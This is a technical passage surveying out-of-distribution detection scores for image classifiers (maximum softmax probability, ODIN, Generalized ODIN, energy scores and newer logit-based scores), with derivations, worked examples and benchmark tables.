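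Temperature scaling can, however, fix a rounding problem with MSP. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, the largest probability rounds to exactly 1 when its logit leads the others by about 17, so all such inputs tie. Jaeger and colleagues found that this happened to 82% of CIFAR-10 test images with one highly accurate classifier. With 64-bit arithmetic, its AUROC for telling correct predictions from errors rose from 85.9% to 94.9%. They recommend either 64-bit arithmetic or temperature scaling before the softmax, and warn that published comparisons may have understated MSP's performance because of this rounding.

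### Detecting errors and novel inputs together

MSP also catches many ordinary misclassifications. In the 2016 experiments, its AUROC for separating correct from incorrect predictions was 97% on MNIST, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, trace this to the training loss, which pushes the softmax output towards the true probability of each class given the image. If the output matched those probabilities exactly, MSP would be the probability that the prediction is right. The classifier would then be wrong about half the time on familiar images with D's logits, so it would be sensible to flag them.

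The standard OOD test penalises that flag, but many systems would want to reject both errors and novel inputs, and Xia and Bouganis show that this changes which score is best. They trained a classifier on 200 ImageNet classes and measured how well each score separated its correct predictions from its errors and from OOD images:

| Score | AUROC, correct predictions against errors | AUROC, correct predictions against OOD images |
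|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Entropy | 90.1% | 91.8% |
| Energy score | 82.1% | 92.1% |

The energy score's AUROC is one point higher than MSP's on OOD images and eight points lower on errors. For a mixture of OOD images and errors, AUROC is the average of the two columns, weighted by how common each kind is, so energy beats MSP only if errors make up less than about 11% of the inputs that should be rejected. This classifier was wrong on 19% of ID images, so energy would need more than about three OOD inputs for every two ID ones to beat MSP.

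Later tests mostly agree that softmax probabilities are useful for detecting misclassifications. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that simple probability-based scores detect misclassifications best, on both convolutional networks and vision transformers, while other families of scores detect OOD inputs best. *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) found that MSP was the best of the scores it tested at identifying misclassified images, but not at detecting OOD ones. On medical images, *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found no advanced score that consistently beat softmax confidence at catching errors.

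Joint tests of misclassification and OOD detection are rarer, and their results are more mixed. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) combined ID and OOD images and computed the share of accepted inputs that were misclassified or OOD, averaged over all thresholds (lower is better).

| Score | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD | CIFAR-100, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD |
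|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 24.1% | 9.8% | 20.3% | 36.8% |
| Maximum logit | 30.3% | 15.7% | 20.4% | 34.6% |
| Energy score | 35.6% | 21.4% | 20.6% | 34.6% |
| ReAct | 29.1% | 13.2% | 21.4% | 33.6% |

MSP was the best of the 19 scores tested on ImageNet with near-OOD images, but most of the others beat it on CIFAR-100 with far-OOD images. MSP therefore suits joint detection better when errors are common or the novel inputs are hard to detect than when many of the inputs to reject are easily recognised as novel.

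A system can also combine MSP with a second score. Xia and Bouganis lower the MSP-based score when a measure of the features looks abnormal and leave it almost unchanged otherwise. One version raised AUROC on OOD images from 91.0% to 92.6% and lowered AUROC on errors by less than 0.2 points. Li, Sha and colleagues instead give each score its own threshold and accept only inputs that pass both. Their main results for this method are optimistic because they choose the best pair of thresholds on the test data, and a pair chosen that way can't do worse than MSP alone. In a fairer trial, they set the thresholds for MSP and ReAct using CIFAR-10 as the OOD data and then tested on MNIST. The pair had an F1 score of 26.0%, compared with 24.4% for MSP and 24.9% for ReAct. F1 here balances the share of accepted inputs that are correct against the share of ID inputs correctly accepted.

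Shin and Kim combined MSP with a distance from the features of correctly classified training images. The combination gave small but consistent gains in predicting errors on altered or unusual images of known classes, matching or beating MSP in 382 of 385 tests. Used alone, a distance measured within the predicted class beat one measured against all the training data by 5.6 points of AUROC. Adding MSP to both shrank the difference to about 0.2 points, because MSP already contained most of the same information about how well the classes separate.

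## ODIN: a high softmax temperature and a small change to the input

ODIN, short for "out-of-distribution detector for neural networks", uses the largest softmax probability as its score, as MSP does, but computes it at a high temperature and on a slightly altered copy of the image. Liang, Li and Srikant introduced it in 2017, a year after MSP. The classifier still labels the original image, so its accuracy stays the same.

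### The algorithm

ODIN has two settings besides the threshold: the temperature T and a step size ε. It scores an image x as follows.

1. Run the classifier on x. Let m be the class with the largest logit.
2. Divide every logit by T, typically 1000, and apply the softmax. The probability of class m is S(x; T) = exp(z_m/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T).
3. Run backpropagation through the network to get the gradient of log S(x; T) with respect to the image. The gradient has one entry for each pixel value, which is the rate at which log S changes with that value.
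4. Move each pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the score: x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ log S(x; T)).
5. Run the classifier on x̃ and take the largest softmax probability at temperature T as the score.
6. Compare the score with the threshold λ.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a step of ε = 0.0014 is about a third of the difference between adjacent brightness levels in an 8-bit image. Liang and colleagues adapted this step from adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image to lower the probability of its correct class. ODIN instead raises the probability of the class the network already predicts, so it doesn't need the correct label.

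### What the temperature does

Let Δ_j = z_m − z_j be the gap between the top logit and the logit of class j. At temperature T, the earlier expression for MSP in terms of these gaps becomes

1 / S(x; T) = Σ_j exp(−Δ_j/T),

where the sum covers all K classes. If T is much larger than the gaps, exp(−Δ/T) is close to 1 − Δ/T + Δ²/(2T²), so

1 / S(x; T) ≈ K − (K − 1) [U1/T − U2/(2T²)].

Here U1 is the average gap over the other K − 1 classes, and U2 is the average squared gap. Both terms shrink as T grows, but the U2 term shrinks faster. At T = 1000 every score is close to 1/K, and the ranking depends almost entirely on U1. Liang and colleagues prove that the detection error approaches a constant as T goes to infinity, and in their tests the error hardly changed above T = 100.

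U1 is proportional to the largest logit minus the average logit. It therefore resembles the maximum logit score but, like MSP, does not change when the same constant is added to every logit.

At T = 1, by contrast, the probability depends mostly on the gap between the top two logits, which is why similar classes lower MSP. For a CIFAR-10 picture of a dog, Liang and colleagues found that the logit for "cat" was close to the top one, while those for "car" and "truck" were much lower. For an unfamiliar image, the logits below the top one were close together. More generally, when they compared images with the same U1, the ID images tended to have a larger U2, which lowers the score at moderate temperatures. A high temperature removes this effect. The logits (10, 9, 0) and (10, 8, 8), whose order by score reversed under temperature scaling, have average gaps from the top logit of 5.5 and 2.

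In the invented network, the change makes no difference to the ranking:

| Input | Gaps | U1 | MSP | Score at T = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, familiar | 5, 6 | 5.5 | 0.991 | 0.33456 |
| B, one outsized activation | 9, 9 | 9 | 0.9998 | 0.33534 |
| C, weakly activated | 5, 6 | 5.5 | 0.991 | 0.33456 |
| D, ambiguous | 0, 5.6 | 2.8 | 0.499 | 0.33395 |
| E, same activations as A | 5, 6 | 5.5 | 0.991 | 0.33456 |

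D still has the lowest score and B the highest, and C and E still tie with A. ODIN can therefore separate these inputs better than MSP only by changing the image.

### What the change to the image does

For a small change to the image, the change in log S is approximately the sum, over all pixel values, of the change in each value times its gradient entry. ODIN gives each change the same sign as its gradient entry, so no term is negative, and

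log S(x̃; T) ≈ log S(x; T) + ε ‖∇ log S(x; T)‖₁,

where ‖ ‖₁ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The step raises the score of nearly every image, familiar or not. It improves detection only if it raises the scores of ID images more. Liang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images did tend to have larger gradient norms than most OOD images, even when the two had the same softmax score. This is an observation about trained networks, and they did not derive it from anything more basic.

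At a high temperature log S is, to a good approximation, a constant plus a multiple of U1, so the two parts of ODIN combine into one expression:

U1(x̃) ≈ U1(x) + ε ‖∇U1(x)‖₁.

The invented network has no pixels, so we also have to assume values for its gradients. Suppose the gradient of U1 has norm 1,000 for A and 400 for C. With ε = 0.0014, A rises from 5.5 to 6.9 and C rises to 6.06, so a threshold between them would flag C. B is harder to flag because it starts 3.5 above A. A would score higher than B only if its gradient norm exceeded B's by more than 2,500.

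ODIN could even separate E from A. Two images can produce the same activations through different patterns of active units in the earlier layers, and their gradients with respect to the pixels may then differ. No score computed from the activations alone can distinguish such images. However, the novel image will not necessarily have the smaller gradient.

Later work has cast doubt on how general the gradient pattern is. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that the same perturbation shifts the scores of OOD inputs more than those of ID inputs. Its method therefore searches for a perturbation that lowers the score, the opposite of ODIN's step. To first order, this helps when OOD gradients are larger, whereas ODIN's step helps when ID gradients are larger.

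Temperature may explain part of the disagreement. At T = 1, the gradient of log S is the sum of p_j ∇(z_m − z_j) over the classes. This gradient is close to zero when the classifier is confident, because the other classes then have small probabilities. For input A, the two rival classes have probabilities of 0.7% and 0.2%. The MSP of a confidently classified ID image therefore barely changes under a small perturbation. At T = 1000, every p_j is close to 1/K, and this effect disappears.

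*On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021) found that the perturbation brought no further improvement on ImageNet and set ε to zero. ODIN then reduces to temperature scaling and ranks images by U1.

*How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung and colleagues, 2022) questions the value of gradients more broadly. It compares seven scores based on gradients with respect to the network's weights, using every pairing of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and images of house numbers. The best of the seven had an average AUROC of 92.6%, while two scores that used only the class probabilities reached 93.3% and 93.5%. The differences are small, and the comparison did not include ODIN, which uses gradients with respect to the image.

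### The original results

Liang and colleagues tested ODIN mainly on two kinds of convolutional network, DenseNet and Wide ResNet. The table gives FPR95 for some of their tests. TinyImageNet is a set of photographs in 200 classes.

| Network and known classes | OOD inputs | MSP | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 4.3% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 38.9% | 23.4% |
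| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 67.8% | 17.3% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 95.4% | 0.2% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.1% | 47.2% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 81.4% |
| DenseNet, 80 classes of CIFAR-100 | The other 20 classes | 84.1% | 81.1% |

The best-known result, the fall from 34.7% to 4.3%, came from a fairly easy test. The cropped images are random 32-by-32-pixel patches of larger photographs, so many show only part of an object, whereas CIFAR images show whole objects. By a statistical measure of distance between sets of images, the patches were about seven times as far from the training classes as the 20 withheld classes were.

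ODIN still accepted about four in five images from those 20 withheld classes, which come from the same dataset as the known ones. Liang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an apple, which belonged to a known class, and a red pepper, which did not. The two images had very similar logits. In both cases the second and third largest were close to the largest, so the images could not be distinguished by either the average gap or the spread.

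ODIN also made a modest gain over MSP in a later test on other difficult images. *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) compared detectors on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, using four OOD sets that resemble the training data. ODIN's average FPR95 was 83.8%, and MSP's was 88.7%.

The improvement can also look smaller when measured by AUROC instead of FPR95. For the CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet and TinyImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, ODIN cut FPR95 from 45.6% to 25.5% but raised AUROC only from 91.0% to 92.1%. Liang and colleagues had chosen T and ε to minimise FPR95, which favours ODIN on that measure.

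ODIN also gives lower scores to many ID images that the classifier gets wrong. With the threshold set to accept 80% of ID images, the DenseNet correctly classified 98.5% of those accepted and about 82% of those flagged as OOD.

### Tuning on the images to be detected

Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's settings separately for each OOD dataset, using 1,000 images held out from it. They tried ten temperatures from 1 to 1000 and 21 values of ε from 0 to 0.004, kept the pair with the lowest FPR95, and tested it on the remaining images. A deployed system has no such sample, because its operators don't know in advance what unfamiliar inputs will arrive.

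Liang and colleagues replied that the choice of tuning data appeared to be unimportant. They tuned ODIN on each of seven OOD sets and tested each choice on all seven. For the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, six of the seven tuning sets led to identical results. The exception was cropped images from LSUN, a set of scene photographs, for which the best ε was zero. That exception is useful, because it isolates the effect of temperature. These are the FPR95 figures for the five sets of photographs:

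| OOD inputs | MSP | T = 1000, ε = 0 | T = 1000, ε = 0.0014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 40.7% | 14.9% | 7.5% |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3% | 8.1% | 13.8% |
| LSUN, resized | 33.6% | 10.4% | 4.8% |
| iSUN scenes, resized | 37.2% | 12.6% | 6.3% |

Temperature accounts for most of the improvement on this network. The change to the image roughly halves the remaining errors on the resized sets, which have artefacts that make them easier to detect, but it worsens detection of the cropped LSUN images.

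Both versions are far better than MSP here, which gives the reply some support. However, all seven tuning sets were noise or photographs from quite different sources. For the 20 withheld classes of CIFAR-100, tuning selected T = 1 and ε = 0.0002, which is almost plain MSP. So the best settings for detecting unfamiliar scenes are not the best for detecting new classes that closely resemble the known ones. Even tuning on the withheld classes improved detection by only three points.

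Zhang and colleagues later tuned ODIN on OOD images from classes that did not appear in the test sets. Its AUROC was 0.4 to 5.2 points lower than MSP's on all four of their near-OOD benchmarks, but higher on three of the four far-OOD benchmarks.

Some researchers now skip tuning. *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (2026) uses T = 1000 and ε = 0.0014 throughout, because choosing ε with labelled OOD images would break its rule against using such labels.

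### Generalized ODIN

*Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) removed the need for OOD data in two ways. The simpler one, which can be applied to ordinary ODIN, fixes T at 1000 and chooses the ε that gives the highest average score on a validation set of ID images. The reasoning is that the step raises ID scores more than OOD scores, so a step that raises ID scores a lot should also widen the gap. This depends on the same gradient pattern as ODIN, and the procedure doesn't measure how much the step raises OOD scores.

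ODIN can perform worse when it is tuned without OOD data. On the CIFAR-10 DenseNet with resized TinyImageNet images, ODIN had an FPR95 of 7.6% when tuned on OOD images and 48.1% when tuned on ID images alone, only slightly better than the 52.6% of MSP. Tuning on OOD images gave better results in four of six such comparisons, and tuning on ID images alone did in the other two. The smallest ε that Hsu and colleagues tried was 0.0025, larger than the 0.0014 that had worked best on a CIFAR-10 DenseNet. If the two papers measure ε on the same scale, the coarse search may explain some of the increase in FPR95.

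The other change is to the classifier. Hsu and colleagues start from the observation that a softmax probability takes for granted that the input is ID. By the rule for conditional probability,

P(class k | ID, x) = P(class k and ID | x) / P(ID | x).

Suppose an unfamiliar image has a probability of 0.1 of being in-distribution, and a probability of 0.09 of being both in-distribution and a dog. The classifier's confidence in "dog" is then 0.09/0.1, or 90%. A detector would do better to use the joint probability, which is only 0.09.

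To encourage the network to learn the two parts separately, they write each logit as a fraction. In the version they found most robust,

z_k = cos θ_k / g(h),

where θ_k is, as before, the angle between h and the weight vector of class k, and g is a learned function of the features with values between 0 and 1. The function g acts as a temperature that varies from one input to another. Training uses the ordinary loss and only ID images. The detector then discards g and uses the largest cos θ_k as the score, after an ODIN-style change to the image. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that this structure encourages the intended separation but doesn't guarantee it.

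Generalized ODIN had an FPR95 of 4.2% in the test where ordinary ODIN had 48.1% without OOD data. But it requires training a new classifier, so it is not a post-hoc method. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 also fell, from 77.0% to 75.9% with a DenseNet and from 78.5% to 75.8% with another network.

Hsu and colleagues also separated new classes from new styles, using a dataset of 345 classes that appear as photographs, sketches and quick drawings. They trained a classifier on photographs of about half the classes and measured AUROC, with both versions of ODIN tuned only on ID images:

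| OOD inputs | MSP | ODIN | Generalized ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of new classes | 75.1% | 69.9% | 69.8% |
| Sketches of known classes | 75.5% | 80.7% | 84.5% |
| Sketches of new classes | 81.8% | 85.7% | 89.1% |
| Quick drawings of known classes | 78.8% | 96.4% | 96.9% |

Both versions did worse than MSP when only the class was new and better whenever the style changed. For a user who wants to detect only new classes, ODIN's higher AUROC on sketches of known classes would be a disadvantage. The result suggests that some of ODIN's success on other datasets comes from differences in how the images look.

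In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, Generalized ODIN reached an AUROC of 95.5% on far-OOD images with a CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with 90.7% for MSP. On near-OOD images with an ImageNet classifier, it reached 70.8%, compared with 76.0% for MSP.

### The cost of the extra passes

MSP needs one forward pass through the network, which the classifier performs anyway. ODIN adds a backward pass and another forward pass, and the network has to keep its intermediate results in memory for the backward pass. *Gradient Short-Circuit* measured the cost on a single graphics card:

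| Images processed together | ODIN's running time relative to MSP | Peak memory, MSP | Peak memory, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.05 times | 2.3 GB | 3.8 GB |
| 4 | 2.52 times | 2.6 GB | 4.2 GB |
| 16 | 1.83 times | 3.9 GB | 5.6 GB |

The extra computation matters most for a system that must process each image as it arrives, such as a car's camera. With ε = 0, ODIN can compute the score from the logits of the original forward pass, with almost no extra computation.

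## Energy scores

The energy score combines all of a classifier's logits into one number without first converting them to probabilities. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* as a direct replacement for MSP. The energy of an input x is

E(x) = −T log Σ_k exp(z_k/T),

where the sum covers all K classes and T is a temperature, which Liu and colleagues recommend leaving at 1. Familiar inputs should have low energy, so the detector uses the negative energy as its score:

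−E(x) = log(exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)).

The sum inside the logarithm is the denominator of the softmax formula, so the score needs no extra pass through the network. With T at 1, the threshold is the only setting to choose. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned classifiers to widen the energy gap between ID and OOD inputs, but the score works without fine-tuning.

### The link to energy-based models

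An energy-based model is a way of describing a probability distribution. It assigns a number E(x) to every possible input and defines the density of x as

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z,

where Z is the integral of exp(−E) over all possible inputs. Inputs with low energy have high density. Almost any function can serve as E, but Z is usually impossible to compute. A detector doesn't need it, because Z is the same for every input and has no effect on their ranking.

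Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* that a classifier's logits can supply an energy function. They treat exp(z_k)/Z as the joint density of the image x and the label k. Summing over the labels gives the density of the image alone, and its energy is −log Σ_k exp(z_k). Dividing the joint density by the image's density cancels Z and gives the ordinary softmax probabilities. Grathwohl and colleagues then trained networks to make the density fit real images. Liu and colleagues applied the same energy formula to ordinary classifiers without that training.

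### What the energy keeps and MSP discards

Let z_max be the largest logit. Taking the logarithm of MSP gives

log MSP = z_max − log Σ_k exp(z_k) = z_max + E(x).

Unlike MSP, the energy score depends on the overall level of the logits. Adding a constant c to every logit raises the energy score by c but leaves MSP unchanged.

The same identity can be rearranged as

−E(x) = z_max + (−log MSP).

The term in brackets is between 0 and log K, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand. It is close to zero when the classifier is confident, so the energy score is then almost the same as the maximum logit. When the classifier is unsure, the term is larger and raises the score. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* that large logits for the other classes increase the energy score but decrease MSP.

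For the five inputs to the invented network, the score works out as follows:

| Input | Maximum logit | −log MSP | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, familiar | 8.5 | 0.009 | 8.509 |
| B, one outsized activation | 10 | 0.000 | 10.000 |
| C, weakly activated | 6 | 0.009 | 6.009 |
| D, ambiguous | 8.1 | 0.695 | 8.795 |
| E, same activations as A | 8.5 | 0.009 | 8.509 |

Unlike MSP, the energy score separates C from A. But it misses D, which MSP detects, because D's two large logits give it a higher score than A's single large logit gives A. Like MSP, the energy score ranks B as the most familiar input and doesn't separate E from A.

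The score also misses differences in activations that barely change the logits. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) proves a bound which implies that familiar and novel inputs have similar energy score distributions if their features are similar in the main directions of variation and the other directions barely affect the final layer's output.

A high temperature helps ODIN but harms the energy score. Liu and colleagues tried temperatures T up to 1000 and found that larger values made ID and OOD inputs harder to separate. When T is large, T log Σ exp(z_k/T) is approximately T log K plus the average logit, so the score ranks inputs by their average logit. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that this average is often similar for ID and OOD images. At high temperature, ODIN's score depends instead on how far the top logit exceeds the average.

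### The original results

Liu and colleagues illustrate the score by giving a CIFAR-10 classifier two images, a CIFAR-10 picture and a photograph of a house number from the SVHN dataset. The softmax confidences were 1.0 and 0.99, while the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11. By the identity above, the largest logits must have been about 11.2 and 7.1, so the maximum logit would have separated this pair equally well.

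They then compared the energy score with MSP on six OOD datasets, using a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10:

| OOD inputs | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, energy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iSUN scenes | 56.03% | 33.68% | 89.83% | 92.62% |
| Places365 scenes | 59.48% | 40.14% | 88.20% | 89.89% |
| Textures | 59.28% | 52.79% | 88.50% | 85.22% |
| SVHN house numbers | 48.49% | 35.59% | 91.89% | 90.96% |
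| LSUN scenes, cropped | 30.80% | 8.26% | 95.65% | 98.35% |
| LSUN scenes, resized | 52.15% | 27.58% | 91.37% | 94.24% |
| Average | 51.04% | 33.01% | 90.90% | 91.88% |

Replacing MSP with the energy score cut average FPR95 by 18.03 percentage points, or about a third, but raised average AUROC by only one point. ODIN's average FPR95 was 35.7%, slightly worse than the energy score's. The energy score's gain over MSP was smaller on CIFAR-100, where FPR95 was 80.4% for MSP, 74.6% for ODIN and 73.6% for the energy score.

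On Textures and SVHN, the energy score had a better FPR95 but a worse AUROC than MSP. To see how this can happen, suppose two scores, P and Q, are each applied to 20 ID inputs and 10 OOD inputs.

- Score P puts 18 of the ID inputs above every OOD input and the other two below all of them. Its AUROC is 90%. To accept 19 of the 20 ID inputs, however, the threshold must lie below every OOD input, so FPR95 is 100%.
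- Score Q puts all the ID inputs above eight of the OOD inputs and below the other two. Its AUROC is only 80%, but its FPR95 is 20%.

MSP probably behaves a little like P. It gives low scores to familiar but ambiguous images, which lowers the threshold needed to accept 95% of ID images. The energy score penalizes ambiguous images less, but it gives very high scores to some novel inputs with large logits, as Q does. On SVHN, the energy score accepted fewer house numbers than MSP at the standard threshold, but its AUROC was lower, so it must have accepted more of them at some other thresholds.

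The original result and a later test that appears to contradict it may use different definitions of FPR95. In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 had an average FPR95 of 37.2% with MSP and 48.3% with the energy score, although their AUROCs were almost equal, at 89.8% and 90.0%. The paper defines FPR95 as the share of OOD inputs accepted, but it follows the OpenOOD protocol. According to *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026), OpenOOD's evaluation code uses the opposite convention, with OOD as the positive class. If the CIFAR-10 figures also use that convention, the two results are compatible. Under it, P has an FPR95 of 10% and Q has one of 100%, the reverse of their order under the usual convention.

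Results also vary with the network. Shijo and colleagues tested six ImageNet classifiers on six OOD datasets. The energy score had a lower average FPR95 than MSP on four of the classifiers but a higher AUROC on only one, a small convolutional network called MobileNetV3. On the three transformers, it improved FPR95 and worsened AUROC, the same combination that Liu and colleagues found on Textures and SVHN.

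### Whether the energy tracks the density of the data

Liu and colleagues explain the score's success by saying that it is "theoretically aligned with the probability density" of the input, whereas MSP is biased. Some later papers repeat the argument. *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) calls the energy score "provably aligned" with density. *ETran* (2023) substitutes the density into the identity for MSP and gets

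log MSP = −log p(x) + z_max − log Z.

Since z_max varies from one input to another, it concludes that MSP does not follow p(x) and is less reliable for OOD detection.

The algebra is correct, but p(x) here is the density defined by the logits, so the energy score follows it by definition. It does not follow that the score also tracks the density of the images from which the training data came.

Ordinary training does not determine a classifier's energy score. The cross-entropy loss for an image with label y is −log p_y, which depends only on the class probabilities. As *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) notes, adding any function c(x) to all the logits leaves those probabilities unchanged. Adding g(x) + E(x) to every logit of a trained classifier, where E(x) is its original energy and g(x) is any function, therefore keeps its predictions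 and loss the same but makes its energy score g(x). A classifier can thus have the same loss with any energy score, including one that ranks images of house numbers above every training image.

Liu and colleagues' argument for alignment concerns the direction in which training moves the logits. Writing −z_y as the energy of the image paired with its correct label, the loss is

−z_y + log Σ_k exp(z_k).

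A gradient step raises the correct class's logit, z_y, in proportion to 1 − p_y and lowers each other logit z_j in proportion to p_j, where p is the softmax probability. The energy score is close to the largest logit, which is usually z_y, so "Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" concludes that training raises the scores of familiar images overall.

This is right for images that the network already classifies with some confidence. The derivative of the energy score with respect to z_k is p_k, so a small step on an image's own logits changes its score in proportion to

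p_y(1 − p_y) − Σ_{j≠y} p_j².

This is positive whenever p_y is above one half. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, where the first class is correct, it is 0.085. With 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45 it is −0.315, so a step on a badly misclassified image lowers the score. The argument also doesn't cover unfamiliar images. Their logits come from the same weights, so raising the scores of training images may raise theirs too. Grathwohl and colleagues dealt with this by adding a second loss term that raises the density at real images and lowers it at images sampled from the model.

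If the loss doesn't determine the common shift, something else in training must. *Noether's Learning Dynamics* (2021) treats this freedom as a symmetry of the loss and discusses how the learning rule can break such symmetries. For example, the gradients of the loss with respect to the logits always sum to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the final layer's weight vectors. Adding weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, pulls that sum towards zero. Once it reaches zero, the logits of every input average zero, provided the constant terms also sum to zero. The common shift is then the same for all inputs, whether frequent or rare.

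In such a network, the full set of softmax probabilities determines the logits, so MSP and the energy score differ only in how they summarise the gaps between logits. The invented network has a fourth activation that raises all the logits together, so it probably exaggerates what the energy score gains by keeping their overall size.

The earlier two-class example for distant inputs shows how much energy and density can differ. Its training examples lie near x = 2 and x = 4, where the energy scores are 2.1 and 6.1. At x = 3, between the groups, the score is 3.7, higher than for the first group. At x = 10, far from all the data, it is 24. If x can be any number, Z is infinite and the formula does not define a density. Changing the second logit from 3h_2 to h_2 stopped confidence from rising at large x, but the energy score would still grow without limit.

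Experiments also suggest that the score does not owe its success to density. All the classifiers in this table learned CIFAR-10, and the figures are AUROCs:

| Network and score | SVHN house numbers | CIFAR-100 | CelebA faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained as a density, log density | 67% | 67% | 75% |
| Trained as a density, MSP | 89% | 87% | 79% |
| Ordinary classifier, energy score | 91% | 87% | 78% |

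The log density and the energy score are the same formula apart from a constant. On house numbers, this formula worked much better in Liu and colleagues' ordinary classifier than in the network Grathwohl and colleagues trained to model density. The networks differed in other ways too, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the density-trained network's MSP also beat its log density on all three datasets. Elflein (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, likewise found that models trained as energy-based densities were not inherently better at OOD detection than other density estimators on most datasets.

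One of the original paper's authors, Yixuan Li, later helped to qualify its claim. Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, prove that the energy score of an unconstrained classifier need not reflect log-density. They then describe conditions under which a similar score does. Each feature vector h has length 1, all classes are equally common, and the density of class k at h is proportional to exp(μ_k·h/τ), where μ_k is a unit vector marking the centre of the class. Adding up the class densities gives

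τ log Σ_k exp(μ_k·h/τ) = τ log p(h) + constant.

The left side is an energy score with logits μ_k·h and temperature τ. The density is over feature vectors, not images, and the result holds only if the features follow the assumed distribution. Training encourages this but doesn't guarantee it, because the loss depends only on class probabilities. Multiplying the joint density of features and labels by any positive function of h doesn't change those probabilities.

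Burapacheep and Li's method outperformed the energy score of an ordinary classifier on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. Average FPR95 was 15.3% rather than 38.4% on far-OOD images, and 48.2% rather than 60.6% on a near-OOD set. However, the method requires training the classifier differently, so the improvement can't be credited to the density interpretation alone.

### Newer scores from the whole logit vector

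Several scores from 2025 and 2026 also use many logits but combine them differently. LogitGap, proposed in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, averages the gaps between the top logit and the others. The average over all classes is U1, the quantity behind ODIN's high-temperature score. LogitGap's new step is to use only the N largest logits, because the logits of the least likely classes overlap heavily between ID and OOD images and add noise. One version sets N to 20% of the number of classes. Another chooses N using at most 100 ID images and artificial OOD features made from them.

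LogitGap, like MSP, doesn't change when the same constant is added to every logit. It still outperformed the energy score on CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with the names of the classes. With ImageNet's classes as the known classes and three sets of new classes as OOD inputs, LogitGap's average AUROC was 79.2%, compared with 77.2% for a softmax score and 74.8% for the energy score.

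Shijo and colleagues let the data decide whether each logit should count for or against an input. They sort the logits of each image by size, so that the tenth largest, for example, can be compared across images whatever class it belongs to. Their method, ATLI, then works in three steps:

1. Make artificial OOD examples by blending pairs of training images from different classes and by sampling unlikely feature vectors.
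2. Find the 10% of ranks whose logits best separate these examples from the training images. Give each rank a plus sign if its logit is larger on average for the training images, and a minus sign if it is smaller.
3. Rescale the logits at each rank to a common scale. The score is the top logit plus the average of the selected logits with their signs.

Counting the other logits negatively, as MSP does, worked best on a ResNet-50d, while counting them positively, as the energy score does, worked best on MobileNetV3. Over six ImageNet classifiers, average FPR95 was 56.4% for the energy score, 54.5% for maximum logit and 47.8% for ATLI. Estimating the settings from 1,000 training images instead of 100,000 raised ATLI's average only to 48.1%. But the artificial examples are not always reliable, since ATLI's FPR95 on MobileNetV3 was 65.4%, slightly worse than the energy score's 64.3%.

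Gursoy and Mansard tried to remove a possible bias from the energy score. Some classes may have larger logits than others on all inputs, so they subtracted each class's average logit on ID images before computing the energy. The change didn't help: average AUROC was 81.3%, compared with 81.8% for the standard score. Their tests also compared logit-based scores on four ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and RegNet) and two transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-T). These are the AUROCs, averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD images:

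| Score | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.6% | 87.1% | 79.8% | 81.5% |
| Energy score | 82.7% | 92.1% | 70.7% | 77.3% |
| GEN | 83.3% | 92.8% | 83.8% | 85.0% |

GEN is a generalised entropy computed from the largest softmax probabilities. The energy score beat MSP on both convolutional networks and lost to it on both transformers, while GEN beat both scores on all four. *CORE* (2026) reports that logit-based scores were the most consistent family across architectures in its benchmarks, but individual scores in that family can evidently still vary a lot. GEN uses only softmax probabilities, so it can't benefit from a shift common to all the logits. Its lead over the energy score suggests that how the probabilities are spread over several classes is at least as useful for detection as the overall size of the logits.

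## ReAct and later methods that edit activations

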